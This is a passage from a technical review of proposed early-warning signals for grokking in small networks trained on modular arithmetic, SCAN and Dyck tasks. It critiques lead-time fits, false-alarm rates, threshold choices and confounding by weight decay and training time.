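Both papers define the onset as the first step at which the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements. The floor of 20 guards against mistaking noise for an onset when the baseline is close to zero. All the runs used for the scaling fits have a weight decay of 1, and their learning rates vary by a factor of 100 on SCAN and more than 300 on the other tasks.

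The SCAN network learns from 2,048 examples to turn commands into actions. The Dyck network trains on only 50 strings of 24 brackets and predicts the nesting depth at each position. The modular arithmetic networks train on six operations modulo 97 and grok four of them.

| | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 290,000 | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| Rule for T_grok | First step at 90% | 98% at three evaluations in a row | 98% at three evaluations in a row |
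| Runs that grokked | Up to 72 | 12 of 13 | 15 of 16 |
| Runs with a detectable onset | 43 | 11 | 15 |
| Exponent α | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.13 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, the defect preceded grokking in all 12 modular arithmetic runs, by 1,117 steps on average. On SCAN and Dyck, it also came first in every run that grokked and had a detectable onset. The exponents α come from fitting lead time = C · T_grok^α, where T_grok is the grokking time. On SCAN, the lead grew from 53% of the grokking time at the highest learning rate to 97% at the lowest.

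The fits leave out some runs that grokked. One SCAN run generalized at step 2,500 although its defect never met the onset rule. On modular arithmetic, four operations grokked at six learning rates with three seeds each, for up to 72 runs, but only 43 had a detectable onset. Anyone waiting for the defect to rise would have missed grokking in as many as 29 runs. These probably come mostly from the highest learning rates, where the defect peaks at only 20–60, close to the floor of 20, and networks grok in under 1,000 steps.

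The runs without weight decay also weaken the case for the defect as a warning. Xu reports that the defect accelerates comparably in these runs, although they do not generalize. In the two operations that never grok, it reaches 30–50 times its baseline, well past the threshold of ten. Its final size does separate the groups, since it grows at least 513-fold in the grokking runs and at most 47-fold in those two operations. But the curves overlap early in training, when a forecast would be useful. Xu concludes that the rise is a sign of the loss surface reorganizing but does not predict whether the network will generalize.

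*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports no false positives in six control runs on SCAN and Dyck because none of the controls grokked. This is the wrong criterion, since a false positive would be a control whose defect rose past the threshold.

### What an exponent above 1 means

Lead time is T_grok minus the onset, so a plot of lead time against T_grok has T_grok on both axes. The two are bound to correlate. Suppose the onset grows as a power β of the grokking time, and let *f* be the onset divided by T_grok. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the slope at any point is

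α = (1 − βf) / (1 − f) = 1 + f(1 − β) / (1 − f).

This is above 1 whenever β is below 1, so an exponent above 1 means only that the onset grows less than proportionally with the grokking time.

For example, suppose the onset comes at step 10 · T_grok^0.6. The lead is then about 1,040 steps (52% of the run) for a run that groks at step 2,000, and 90,000 steps (90%) for one that groks at step 100,000. Between these two runs, the lead grows on average as T_grok^1.14, close to the published exponents for SCAN and Dyck.

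A signal that always comes at the same early step has β = 0 and an exponent of 1/(1 − f), which is also above 1. Such a signal requires no measurement of the network. Replacing every defect onset on SCAN with step 1,000 gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² (the share of the variation in log lead time that the fit explains) of 0.985, compared with 1.18 and 0.990 for the defect itself. On Dyck, the fixed step gives an exponent of 1.27 and an R² of 0.96, a closer fit than the defect's 0.91.

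The high R² has the same cause. The SCAN runs in the fit grokked between step 1,700 and step 115,000, while the onset never came later than step 3,000. In the slow runs, the lead nearly equals T_grok, so the fit is nearly comparing T_grok with itself.

A power law with an exponent above 1 must also fail in long enough runs, because a lead cannot be longer than the time to grok. The SCAN fit, lead = 0.149 · T_grok^1.18, exceeds that limit when T_grok is above about 39,000 steps. For the slowest run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of nearly 140,000 steps. In shorter runs, a forecaster who sees the onset does not yet know T_grok and cannot always work it out from the fit, since an onset at step 2,000 is consistent with grokking at either about step 8,000 or about step 24,000.

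On Dyck, even the claim that the exponent exceeds 1 depends on one run, which grokked at step 1,200 with an onset at step 1,000. Without that run, the exponent falls from 1.13 to 0.97. (The paper reports 14 runs in this fit, but reproducing the published exponent requires all 15 in its table.) An earlier analysis with three learning rates gave about 0.91. The paper attributes the change to better coverage of learning rates, and the run with the short lead used one of the rates added later.

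### Does the onset predict when a network will grok?

A more informative test is whether the onset predicts T_grok better than facts available earlier, such as the learning rate or the memorization time. The per-run tables for SCAN and Dyck do not include memorization times, but they do allow a comparison with the learning rate. Regressing the logarithm of T_grok on the logarithms of the two predictors gives these results:

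| Share of the variation in log T_grok explained by | SCAN (11 runs) | Dyck (15 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Defect onset | 56% | 46% |
| Learning rate | 71% | 63% |
| Both | 82% | 67% |

The learning rate, which the researcher chooses before training starts, gives a better fit than the defect on both tasks. Adding the onset improves the fit somewhat on SCAN and very little on Dyck. Neither improvement is significant at the 5% level, but with so few runs, a test could easily miss a modest real effect.

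Both predictors benefit from the wide range of learning rates, and they lose most of that advantage when runs at the same learning rate are compared. On Dyck at a rate of 0.0001, the run with the earliest onset (step 1,000) grokked last (step 44,000), and the run with the latest onset (step 13,500) grokked first (step 29,000). At a rate of 0.001, all three runs had their onset at step 200 but grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. The measurements were at least 100 steps apart and may have missed small differences in onset, but these would be little help in predicting grokking times that differ by thousands of steps.

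The paper tracks another signal with the same limitation, the size of W_Q W_K − W_K W_Q, where W_Q and W_K are two of the attention layer's weight matrices. This quantity is zero if the order of multiplication makes no difference. Its local peak comes at step 600 in all three Dyck runs examined and at step 1,500 in all three SCAN runs. The peak comes no later than grokking in any of the six runs, but it cannot help forecast which of them will grok sooner.

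### The same runs under another accuracy threshold

*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* dates grokking a second time in six of its runs, using the first step at which test accuracy reaches 95%. The onsets stay the same, but the mean lead falls from 4,733 steps to 800 on Dyck and from 5,767 to 2,033 on SCAN.

The requirement of three evaluations in a row matters most when accuracy is unstable. On Dyck, runs at the highest learning rate crossed the 98% test accuracy threshold 80–87 times. One of these runs first reached 98% at step 900, the same step as its defect onset, but did not hold it for three evaluations until step 11,900. The published lead of 11,000 steps becomes zero if T_grok is the first crossing. The stricter rule is a sensible definition of stable generalization, but here the lead measures how long accuracy took to settle after first reaching the threshold.

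The threshold also affects the paper's comparison of the defect with the path of the weights. At each checkpoint, Xu computed the weights' displacement from their starting values, then found the share of the variance in these displacements along a single direction, the first principal component. A high share means the weights moved roughly along a line.

On Dyck, this share fell from about 87% to about 52%. In the run the paper describes in detail, the fall began at step 600 and T_grok came at step 2,900, a lead of 2,300 steps. On SCAN, the share was still rising when the network grokked and kept rising afterward. The paper concludes that the first principal component is not a universal precursor, and that the defect is more reliable because it comes first on every task. The SCAN result supports the first conclusion under either accuracy rule. But the Dyck run reached 95% test accuracy at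 step 600, when the share also began to fall, so under that threshold the component has no lead on Dyck either.

### Frequency synchronization

In *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, Sivasankar (2026) looked for an early signal in the network's individual units. In networks that add using sines and cosines, the Frequency Synchronization Degree (FSD) measures how many units in a layer share the same strongest frequency.

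For addition modulo *p*, the calculation starts by running all *p*² pairs of numbers through the network. Averaging a unit's activation over all pairs with the same answer gives that unit a profile of *p* values. A Fourier transform then finds the strongest frequency in each profile. If *m* is the share of units that have the most common strongest frequency,

FSD = (m − c) / (1 − c),

where *c* is 1 divided by the number of possible frequencies, which is *p*/2 rounded down. The result is 1 if every unit has the same strongest frequency and 0 if the units are spread evenly over all frequencies. For *p* = 97 and a layer of 512 units, an FSD of 0.80 means that about 412 units agree.

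FSD can be computed without knowing the finished network's key frequencies, which the restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues requires. But FSD uses the correct answers for the held-out pairs, so anyone who can compute it can also compute test loss.

Sivasankar trained two-layer transformers in nine configurations: five with modulus 97 and different seeds, and one each with moduli 53, 71, 113 and 131. Checkpoints were 500 steps apart. The synchronization step was the first checkpoint with an FSD of at least 0.80, and T_grok was the first with at least 95% validation accuracy. Synchronization came before T_grok in all nine configurations, by 500 to 3,000 steps and by 1,722 on average.

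Sivasankar compared this with the loss after keeping only the seven most common frequencies in the second layer's activations. That loss fell below 0.5 at the same checkpoint as grokking in eight configurations and 1,500 steps afterward in the ninth. Sivasankar concluded that FSD was the earliest available predictor of the circuit's formation. But for modulus 97, guessing gives a loss of about 4.6, so the restricted loss had to fall nearly 90% below that level before it counted. A rule based on the first clear fall in the loss might have changed which measure came first. The two measures also came from different layers.

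#### What the revision withdraws

A revised version, retitled *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, withdraws the claim that FSD is the earliest predictor. It acknowledges that memorization comes before synchronization and that FSD predicts grokking time poorly. It also drops the claim that synchronization causes grokking, which was based on changing the weight decay partway through training.

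The original significance test could not have worked. It shuffled the strongest frequencies among the units 1,000 times and recomputed FSD each time. But FSD depends only on how many units have each frequency, which shuffling doesn't change, so every shuffle returned the same value apart from rounding error. The revision uses untrained networks as the reference instead. With a version of the measure adapted to multiplication modulo 97, 200 untrained networks scored 0.13 on average and at most 0.37, so a value well above zero can arise without training.

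Sivasankar also did not reexamine the nine addition runs for the revision and no longer relies on them, partly because the synchronization steps differed between tables. For the same run with modulus 97, the original paper gives an FSD of 0.84 at step 1,000, but dates the first crossing of 0.80 to step 1,500 in one place and step 2,500 in another. The run grokked at step 4,000, so its lead is 3,000, 2,500 or 1,500 steps, depending on which figure is right. Truong contrasts the original lead with the late fall in effective rank as an example of two measures moving at opposite times around grokking. That contrast now needs new evidence about synchronization.

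#### Nine leads out of nine

Even if the original figures are accurate, nine positive leads establish rather little. If synchronization were equally likely to come before or after grokking, the probability of nine results in the same direction would be about 0.4%. So synchronization does tend to come first in networks like these, but the 95% confidence interval for how often it does so extends down to 66%.

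Many uninformative events also come before grokking, including memorization, which was complete by step 1,000 in the main run. Step 1,000 itself comes before T_grok in all nine configurations, by a mean of 2,389 steps, a longer lead than FSD's. Because all nine networks grokked, we can't tell from them how often synchronization occurs without generalization. The original paper did include one such case, a network without attention. Its FSD passed 0.80 at step 500, but it had not grokked after 15,000 steps.

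The nine runs also illustrate the problem with relating lead time to grokking time. The synchronization step has a correlation of only 0.10 with T_grok, so knowing when a network synchronized gives almost no information about when it would grok. Lead time still has a correlation of 0.78 with T_grok because it is calculated by subtracting the synchronization step from T_grok.

#### Setting thresholds for a fair comparison

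The revision's remaining claim is that learned structure appears earlier when researchers analyze it in terms suited to the task. The original paper found that FSD lagged grokking by 10,000 steps on multiplication, but it averaged activations over pairs with the same sum rather than the same product. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. When Sivasankar averaged by product and ordered the answers by exponent, the signal appeared earlier than with the answers in numerical order. For modulus 97, this happened in 18 to 20 of 20 runs, depending on the threshold and on whether the signal had to persist.

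For this comparison, each measure's threshold was a fixed amount above the 95th percentile of its values in untrained networks. Earlier, unposted drafts required a control measure to reach 0.80 but the proposed measure to reach only 0.50. On one task with 20 runs, the control crossed its threshold before grokking in 1 run when the threshold was 0.80 and in 19 runs when it was 0.50.

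## Forecasting generalization: false alarms and simple baselines

Most of the lead times reported so far come from runs that grokked, so they show how often a signal came before generalization in runs where generalization happened. Someone watching a new run wants to know how likely the network is to generalize, and when, once the signal has appeared.

Ecologists had the same problem when looking for early-warning signals of population collapse. Boettiger and Hastings warned in 2012 against studying these signals only in systems already known to have collapsed. The bird study *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* adds that researchers using simulations and laboratory experiments judge a signal after the outcome is known, while a wildlife manager doesn't know whether a population is about to crash. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false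 positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show early-warning signals but never undergo an abrupt transition. Conversely, Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found that the usual signals can be absent before a collapse even in fairly simple ecological models.

### What a forecast needs

Suppose a lab trains 100 networks and 30 of them grok within the training budget. A signal appears before generalization in all 30, but it also appears in 35 of the other 70. Of the 65 networks that show the signal, 30 (46%) grok. A researcher who looked only at the grokking runs would miss the 35 false alarms and report that the signal was always right.

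That is higher than the 30% base rate of grokking. But predicting grokking whenever the signal appears would be correct for only 65 of the 100 networks, while always predicting failure would be correct for 70. The absence of the signal is more useful, because none of the 35 networks without it grok. The lab could stop those runs early without losing any network that would have grokked.

How often an alarm is right also depends on the base rate, the fraction of runs that grok. If a signal appeared in every run that groks and in half of the runs that don't, an alarm would be right about 95% of the time when 90 of 100 networks grok, but only about 10% of the time when five do. Researchers usually choose settings in which nearly every run groks, so almost any signal looks reliable.

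The false-alarm rate is the share of non-grokking runs that trigger an alarm, which is 50% in the example. The share of alarms that turn out wrong is 54%, and it changes with the share of runs that grok. The false-alarm rate only makes sense for a stated training period, because a network that hasn't generalized by step 6,000 may still do so at step 500,000. Researchers also need to fix the alarm threshold before they see the test runs, since otherwise they can choose it to fit the results. They should report the spread of lead times as well as the average, because a user who needs 500 steps to react can't use a warning that comes 100 steps ahead.

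Finally, a forecast has to be more accurate than one based on what the user already knows: the network's settings, the elapsed training time, how long earlier runs took and, if the user has labeled held-out data, the held-out loss.

### The spectral-entropy threshold

One proposed way to forecast grokking uses spectral entropy, which falls as a network's activations concentrate along fewer directions. Truong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the addition table as training data, a weight decay of 1 and ten random seeds. All ten runs grokked, at an average step (T_grok) of 14,360. Entropy fell from about 0.78 at initialization to an average of 0.609 at T_grok, and the team proposes 0.609 as a critical threshold.

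The paper's own results contradict the claim that entropy fell below 0.609 before generalization in every run. That threshold is the mean entropy at T_grok, where individual runs ranged from 0.584 to 0.654. Since the paper describes entropy as falling steadily throughout, a run that grokked at 0.654 had not yet reached 0.609.

They also trained five more networks with the same settings and reported the results for each. The last two columns below add the median grokking time of the other four runs as a forecast that requires no measurement of the network.

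| Grokking time | Entropy at that step | Median of the other four | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,300 | 0.607 | 11,650 | 5% |
| 11,300 | 0.617 | 12,150 | 8% |
| 12,000 | 0.555 | 11,800 | 2% |
| 9,200 | 0.654 | 12,150 | 32% |
| 26,500 | 0.621 | 11,650 | 56% |

Three of the five networks grokked while their entropy was still above 0.609, so an alarm set at that level would have come too late for them. The entropies at grokking span 0.10, more than half of the total fall from 0.78 to 0.609. The average entropy at grokking is stable across sets of runs (0.611 here), but a forecaster needs the value for a particular run.

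The threshold also changes with the task. It was 0.589 for both multiplication and subtraction, and 0.655 for composing permutations of five objects. (Multiplication and subtraction also have exactly the same mean grokking time of 21,560 steps, which is odd and should be checked against the logs.) An alarm that used the threshold from addition would therefore tend to go off after grokking on the permutation task. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is task-specific and suggest finding it with a short pilot run. But the pilot run has to grok before researchers can measure the threshold, and by then they also know how long grokking takes.

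### Where the 1,020 steps come from

The lead of 1,020 steps comes from a different rule. Truong and colleagues date the collapse to the first evaluation when entropy has dropped by more than 0.05 over the last five evaluations, which they give as 1,000 steps. The drop came before T_grok in all ten runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean lead is 890 to 1,140 steps. The rule uses only past measurements, so someone could apply it during training.

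On the permutation task, however, the rule detected the collapse before grokking in only five of ten runs. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the window, which is long for runs that grok at step 4,380 on average. If they are right, the rule needs retuning for faster tasks, and a user would not know in advance how fast a new task is.

The rule is also hard to reconcile with their formula for the time left, which the next section examines. On the fitted curve, entropy falls by only about 0.02 over the 1,000 steps ending 1,020 steps before grokking, less than half of what the rule requires. The rule must therefore respond to sharper drops in single runs that the fit averages away. It is unknown whether such drops also occur in transformers that never generalize, because all the runs in this test grokked. Only two transformers in the paper failed to grok, both in an experiment that mixed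 the network's representations during training. According to Truong and colleagues, neither crossed the threshold. This is some evidence that a run whose entropy stays high is unlikely to grok, but two runs are too few to show much about false alarms.

### The 12,370-step warning

To forecast the date itself, Truong and colleagues fitted the number of steps left until grokking, ΔT, to the distance between the current entropy and the threshold:

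ΔT = 245,000 · (H̃ − 0.609)^1.65

The formula predicts about 4,700 more steps until grokking at an entropy of 0.70, and about 1,260 at 0.65. The fit explains 54% of the variation in ΔT (R² = 0.543) across 1,428 measurements from the ten runs. The formula is undefined below the threshold, so it can't give a forecast once entropy falls that low, as it did in the run that grokked at 0.555. The fastest of the five additional networks grokked at an entropy of 0.654, when the formula would still have predicted another 1,470 steps.

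The claimed mean advance warning is 12,370 steps. The average run took only 14,360 steps to grok, so the warnings come at about step 2,000 on average, early in the plateau. At the starting entropy of about 0.78, the formula already gives 13,300 steps. This is close to the average grokking time because the formula was fitted to runs with that average, and the network has not yet learned anything that could distinguish it from the others.

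The definition of a warning is the bigger problem. A warning begins at the first step where the predicted grokking time is within 20% of the true one, and nobody can identify that step until the run has grokked. The forecast also doesn't have to stay accurate afterward. If a run groks at step 14,360, a forecaster who says at every step that grokking is 12,000 steps away would earn a warning of 14,360 steps, because the first forecast is within 20% of the truth. At step 10,000, the same forecaster would predict grokking at step 22,000. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the warning. One caption gives it as roughly 15,000 steps, which is longer than the average run took to grok.

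A forecast from earlier runs does about as well by this standard. In the table above, the median grokking step of the other four networks comes within 20% for three of the five, and it is available before training starts. It fails for the networks that grokked at steps 9,200 and 26,500, where a measurement of the network could help by showing early that the run was unusually fast or slow. To test this, researchers would need to publish each run's entropy forecast at fixed steps, such as 2,000, 5,000 and 8,000, next to the forecast from the other runs.

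#### The 3–4% error

Truong and colleagues also report that the formula predicts the grokking time with an average error of 4.1%, or 3.2% when they fit it to nine runs and predict the tenth. They measured these errors one step before grokking. For the average run, 3.2% is about 460 steps, whereas simply predicting that grokking would happen at the next step would have given no error. The percentage looks small because it is a share of the whole grokking time, nearly all of which had already passed.

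Their own estimate of the uncertainty is more informative. Their forecasts of the time left until generalization are typically off by about 3,000 steps, so they give each forecast a 95% interval of roughly ±6,000 steps and advise readers to treat the forecasts as probabilities. When a forecast puts generalization 5,000 steps away, the interval already includes the current step.

They suggest that a user could save 86% of the training budget by stopping soon after entropy crosses the threshold. With their budget of 50,000 steps, that means stopping at step 7,000, before any of the five networks in the table had grokked.

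#### Entropy against other predictors

Entropy predicted the time left much better than the alternatives tested, with an R² of 0.51, against 0.07 for the weight norm and less than zero for training accuracy. A negative R² means a worse fit than guessing the average. Training accuracy could not have worked well, because it reaches 100% within about 500 steps and then stops changing. The weight norm's score is low partly because of the shape of the fitted curve. Its correlation with the time left was 0.43, and if that is an ordinary Pearson correlation, a straight line would have given an R² of about 0.19.

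The comparison leaves out elapsed time and held-out loss. Elapsed time is a weak predictor on the five additional networks. If each is measured every 100 steps, a linear fit on elapsed time explains only about 12% of the variation in the time left until grokking, largely because the slowest run supplies more than a third of the measurements. Elapsed time would probably do better on the ten main runs, whose grokking times were less spread out. Even so, entropy may well contain information that elapsed time does not. Held-out loss is the more serious omission, and the paper does not show whether entropy gives any warning that the loss would not.

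### Entropy collapse without generalization

Truong and colleagues report one clear false alarm, a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that did not grok even though its entropy collapsed. Trained on arithmetic modulo 41, it memorized the training set within 500 steps, and its entropy then fell from 0.76 to 0.15. Test accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A transformer trained on the same task grokked at about step 1,600.

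The MLP's entropy fell much further than that of the ten main transformers, which ended near 0.57. In a layer of 128 units, an entropy of 0.15 corresponds to all the variance being spread evenly over about two directions. So the MLP had learned a very compact representation that didn't help with new examples.

They suggest that the MLP failed because it lacks attention, which helps a network find the right structure. This looks doubtful, because the two-layer network in which Truong and colleagues studied the weight norm two months later is also an MLP, and it groks modular addition, including modulo 41. Something more specific than the lack of attention must explain the earlier MLP's failure, perhaps its embeddings, training data or optimizer settings. That MLP might also have grokked after step 80,000.

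Whatever the reason, a user who relied on the threshold would have expected generalization at any moment and kept training for tens of thousands of steps. One architecture isn't enough to estimate a false-alarm rate, though. The MLP that groks would make a better test, because researchers could vary its training data until only some runs generalized, then count how often entropy collapsed in the rest.

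### An alarm with its false alarms counted

Wang, Ying and Kanamori did count false alarms in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. Every two steps, they record the log-probability that the network gives to the correct answer on each of 100 training examples, and they summarize the 100 values by 19 quantiles, from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Within each 500-step window, they use dynamic mode decomposition to fit a linear rule that predicts each state from the ones just before it. Their signal is the residual, the share of the window's movement that the rule fails to reproduce. It rises when the outputs start to change in a way that a simple linear rule can't describe.

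The alarm sounds when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. The alarm doesn't require held-out data. Neither does spectral entropy, which Truong and colleagues compute from 512 training inputs, so both measures could be useful where labeled test examples are scarce.

Wang and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 for up to 6,000 steps and dated grokking to the first step with 99% test accuracy. They set the alarm rule by rough judgment and did not tune it on the test runs. Then they tried it on new seeds, where five runs grokked and twelve did not, and showed what looser and stricter rules would have done:

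| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught in time | False alarms | Alarms that were right | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × baseline, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 31% | 1,774 steps |
| 10 × baseline, two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 40% | 1,068 steps |
| 20 × baseline, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | 40% | Not given |

Of these runs, 29% grokked, compared with 40% of those in which the chosen rule raised an alarm. A looser rule raises alarms earlier and catches every grokking run, but it also raises them in nearly every run that doesn't grok. The median lead of 1,068 steps counts only alarms that came before grokking. When Wang and colleagues include grokking runs whose alarm came afterward, the median falls to 574 steps.

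All of these figures are reported as very uncertain. The 95% interval is 21% to 79% for the false-alarm rate and 142 to 2,426 steps for the median lead. More non-grokking runs would be the most useful addition. Even a rule that never gave a false alarm would have to be tested on about 59 such runs to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-alarm rate was below 5%.

On another set of seeds, with five runs that grokked and eleven that did not, the same rule raised no alarms. Across both sets, it raised alarms in 4 of the 10 runs that grokked and false alarms in 6 of the 23 that did not. Wang and colleagues take this to mean the rule is sensitive to the choice of seeds, and say they have not validated its threshold.

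#### Reading the settings instead

Wang and colleagues compare the signal with others across all thresholds using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen grokking run scores higher than a randomly chosen non-grokking run. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The residual scored 0.93 on the new seeds, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.

But predicting from weight decay alone would have scored 1. The runs in this test had a weight decay of 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 1. (Wang and colleagues left out runs with a weight decay of 2, which generalized early.) Judging by the number of runs at each setting, the five that grokked were exactly the ones with a weight decay of 1, so all 17 could have been sorted correctly before training began. The residual does not use the setting, but its score may still come largely from telling strong weight decay from weak. A harder test would keep weight decay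 fixed at a level where only some seeds grok.

The weight norm benefits from the same shortcut. On a related set of 22 runs, each run's largest weight norm had an AUROC of 0.98, while its largest residual had 0.41, slightly worse than chance. The residual peaks highest in the runs without weight decay, which is why the alarm compares each run with its own baseline. A maximum over the whole run can include steps after grokking, so it is not a forecast. When Wang and colleagues set alarm thresholds for both signals using the other seeds, the norm never triggered an alarm in a grokking run. The residual triggered one in three of the four grokking runs, with a median lead of 274 steps.

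They present the residual as a way to find periods of training that deserve a closer look, not as a universal predictor. They also tried halving the learning rate when the alarm went off, but this did not reliably speed up grokking and prevented it in one run in ten. They do not compare the alarm with held-out loss, so it is unknown whether the alarm gives more warning. The alternative meaning of a false alarm matters here too, because some of their networks without weight decay did generalize after more than 500,000 steps.

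### The distance ratio

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, proposes a measure that does need labeled held-out data. The Inter/Intra-class Distance Ratio (ILDR) describes how well a network's internal representation separates the possible answers. Take up to 1,500 held-out examples and record the activations just before the output layer. For each answer, find the center of the examples that share it. Then

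ILDR = (mean squared distance between two centers) / (mean squared distance of examples from their own center).

The ratio rises as examples with the same answer draw together and those with different answers move apart. Golwala compares the ratio with its value at step 3,000 and raises a flag when it reaches 2.5 times that value. He chose the threshold on one separate seed and kept it for all the experiments, which is good practice.

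In eight runs on multiplication modulo 97, the ILDR flag always came before 95% test accuracy, by 950 steps on average with a standard deviation of 250. Adding the average lead of the other seven runs to the step at which a run was flagged predicts its grokking time with a typical error of about 240 steps. The simplest baseline, which uses the other runs' average grokking time, has a typical error of about 400 steps. However, the baseline forecast is available from the start and comes within 20% for seven of the eight runs, while the ILDR forecast only becomes available about 950 steps before grokking.

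The measure cannot flag grokking before step 3,100, because Golwala starts the comparison at step 3,000 and evaluates it every 100 steps. When he trained on half of the table, the network grokked at step 3,100 and the flag came at the same step. With 40% of the table, the network had already grokked at step 3,000. Golwala attributes the missing lead to representation and accuracy improving together when data are plentiful, but the rule could not have detected a lead in either run.

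The largest lead, 14,800 steps, comes from a single permutation run that grokked at step 20,200. The weight norm led by 12,600 steps in the same run, although it lagged by 450 steps on average in the eight multiplication runs. In a long run, several measures can look like early predictors.

The false-alarm rate cannot be estimated, because every run that Golwala left alone grokked. Runs failed only when he cut the learning rate to a tenth of its value after the flag. Those failures show that a run can still be stopped at that point, but not how often the flag appears in ordinary runs that fail.

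#### Would held-out accuracy have done the same job?

Golwala compares ILDR with the weight norm and a smoothed gradient, but not with held-out loss. His early-stopping experiment allows a rough check. In five more runs, held-out accuracy 200 steps after the flag was 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99%, on a task where guessing gets about 1%.

An alarm set at 5% held-out accuracy would therefore have triggered at most 200 steps after the ILDR flag in all five runs, and possibly before it. ILDR led grokking by an average of 980 steps in these runs, so the accuracy alarm would have led it by an average of at least 780. Most of the apparent warning comes from defining grokking as 95% accuracy, since accuracy starts to rise much earlier. Held-out loss might have started to change even earlier.

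Both alarms use the same labeled examples, but they differ in how much computation they require. Golwala timed one ILDR measurement at 82 to 136 milliseconds, compared with 3.3 milliseconds for a training step, so measuring ILDR every 100 steps adds roughly 25–41% to the training time. The accuracy alarm requires only the network's answers on those examples, which ILDR already has to run through the network.

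## Weight decay and other shared causes

In the test by Wang and colleagues, weight decay alone would have separated the five runs that grokked from the twelve that did not, so any measure that responds to weight decay would have looked predictive, whether or not it is related to generalization.

Weight decay is a shared cause, or confounder, here. In modular arithmetic, stronger weight decay usually leads to both smaller weights and earlier generalization. The smaller weights may bring generalization forward, or they may be a by-product of weight decay that doesn't affect the timing. Runs with smaller norms would grok earlier in either case, so we can't tell from that pattern which explanation is right.

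Other complexity measures have the same problem, because weight decay affects them too. A calculation by Gning and Dohmatob helps to show why it can lower rank. In their model, two weights, *u* and *v*, affect the output only through their product. For a product of size *m*, the weight-decay penalty (λ/2)(*u*² + *v*²) is smallest when both weights have size √*m*, where it equals λ*m*. Weight decay on the two weights therefore penalizes the size of their product. When a network multiplies two matrices, the corresponding penalty is on the sum of the product's singular values. This tends to push the smallest ones to zero, which lowers the rank. A lower-rank matrix takes fewer numbers to store, so description length can fall as well.

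*Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) links rising sparsity in a network to the combination of weight decay and the size of the initial weights. In a control run with no weight decay and a default initialization, sparsity stayed constant and the network did not grok. The paper attributes the absence of grokking to the constant sparsity. But the control run changed weight decay and initialization together, and either change could have prevented both the rise in sparsity and the grokking, even if sparsity has no effect on grokking. A better test would keep the original weight decay and initialization and hold only the sparsity constant.

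### Comparing runs and following one run

A correlation between runs compares one value of the measure from each run, such as entropy at step 5,000, with T_grok. It can be misleading when the runs have different settings. A correlation within a run uses successive checkpoints of one network, so the settings stay the same. However, any two quantities that drift steadily during training will correlate, even if they are otherwise unrelated.

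The two kinds of correlation can have opposite signs. In the transformers in the entropy paper by Truong and colleagues, the weight norm rises and then levels off, and a higher norm goes with less time left until grokking. In the two-layer network in the weight-norm paper by Truong and colleagues, runs with stronger weight decay have lower norms and grok earlier. These results are compatible because the first mostly reflects the passage of time and the second reflects a change of setting, and the networks also differ. But someone who used the first correlation to choose settings might reduce weight decay to raise the norm, which would probably delay grokking.

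Comparisons between runs also depend on when researchers measure. If they measure effective rank at step 20,000, a network that grokked at step 5,000 has had another 15,000 steps to compress since then, so its low rank may result from grokking early. Measuring before any of the networks has generalized avoids this problem.

### The norm at the moment of grokking

The clearest data on both points come from the weight-norm paper by Truong and colleagues, who trained networks without interfering with their weights and recorded the norm when test accuracy first reached 90%. The norm at grokking was about 49 with a weight decay of 3, about 55 with 1, and about 63 with 0.3. In a separate comparison of five weight decays from 1 to 8, stronger decay brought both a lower norm and earlier grokking. Truong and colleagues give no grokking time for a weight decay of 0.3, but Nanda and colleagues found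 much longer delays under weaker decay.

The norm seems to be a good guide to grokking time across these settings, but not across learning rates. With weight decay fixed at 3, three learning rates spanning a tenfold range gave norms at grokking of 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1, while the grokking time changed sevenfold. A curve fitted to the runs with different weight decays would have predicted almost the same grokking time for all three. On sparse parity, where the answer depends on a few relevant bits among many, a fourfold range of learning rates changed the norm by about 3% and the grokking time by about a factor of four.

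AdamW's update rule suggests a reason. The learning rate multiplies both the loss-driven change in the weights and the shrinkage from weight decay, so raising it speeds up both. Changing the weight decay coefficient changes their relative strength. The learning rate should therefore mostly affect how fast the weight norm approaches equilibrium, while weight decay should affect the equilibrium value.

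The norm at grokking was also stable when the amount of training data changed. On addition modulo 59, it stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the share of data used for training rose from 30% to 65%. Forecasting when the norm will reach about 55 would still give only a rough estimate of when grokking will occur, because the norm falls slowly near the transition. It changed by less than 2% between 80% and 95% test accuracy. If it were falling by 1% per 1,000 steps, a 2% uncertainty in its value at grokking would make the forecast uncertain by 2,000 steps. The forecast would also require knowing the value for each task, which ranged from 42 for addition modulo 29 to 67 for addition modulo 97.

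### Elapsed training as a shared driver

Within a run, the main shared cause is elapsed training. Truong and colleagues report one example, the relationship between spectral entropy and Fourier alignment. Fourier alignment is how closely a network's activations follow the sines and cosines used to solve modular addition. To compute it, they take the ten directions along which the activations vary most, find the sine or cosine of the answer that correlates most strongly with each, and average the ten correlations.

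They measured alignment and entropy every 100 steps in five transformers. Between memorization and grokking, alignment rose from about 0.25 to about 0.62 while entropy fell. The average correlation was −0.82, with a combined p-value below 10⁻¹⁶⁸. They conclude that entropy reflects the formation of the network's Fourier structure.

But a correlation of this size could arise just because both quantities change as training goes on. Suppose entropy correlates with the step number at −0.9 and alignment correlates with it at +0.9. If nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other is −0.9 × 0.9 = −0.81.

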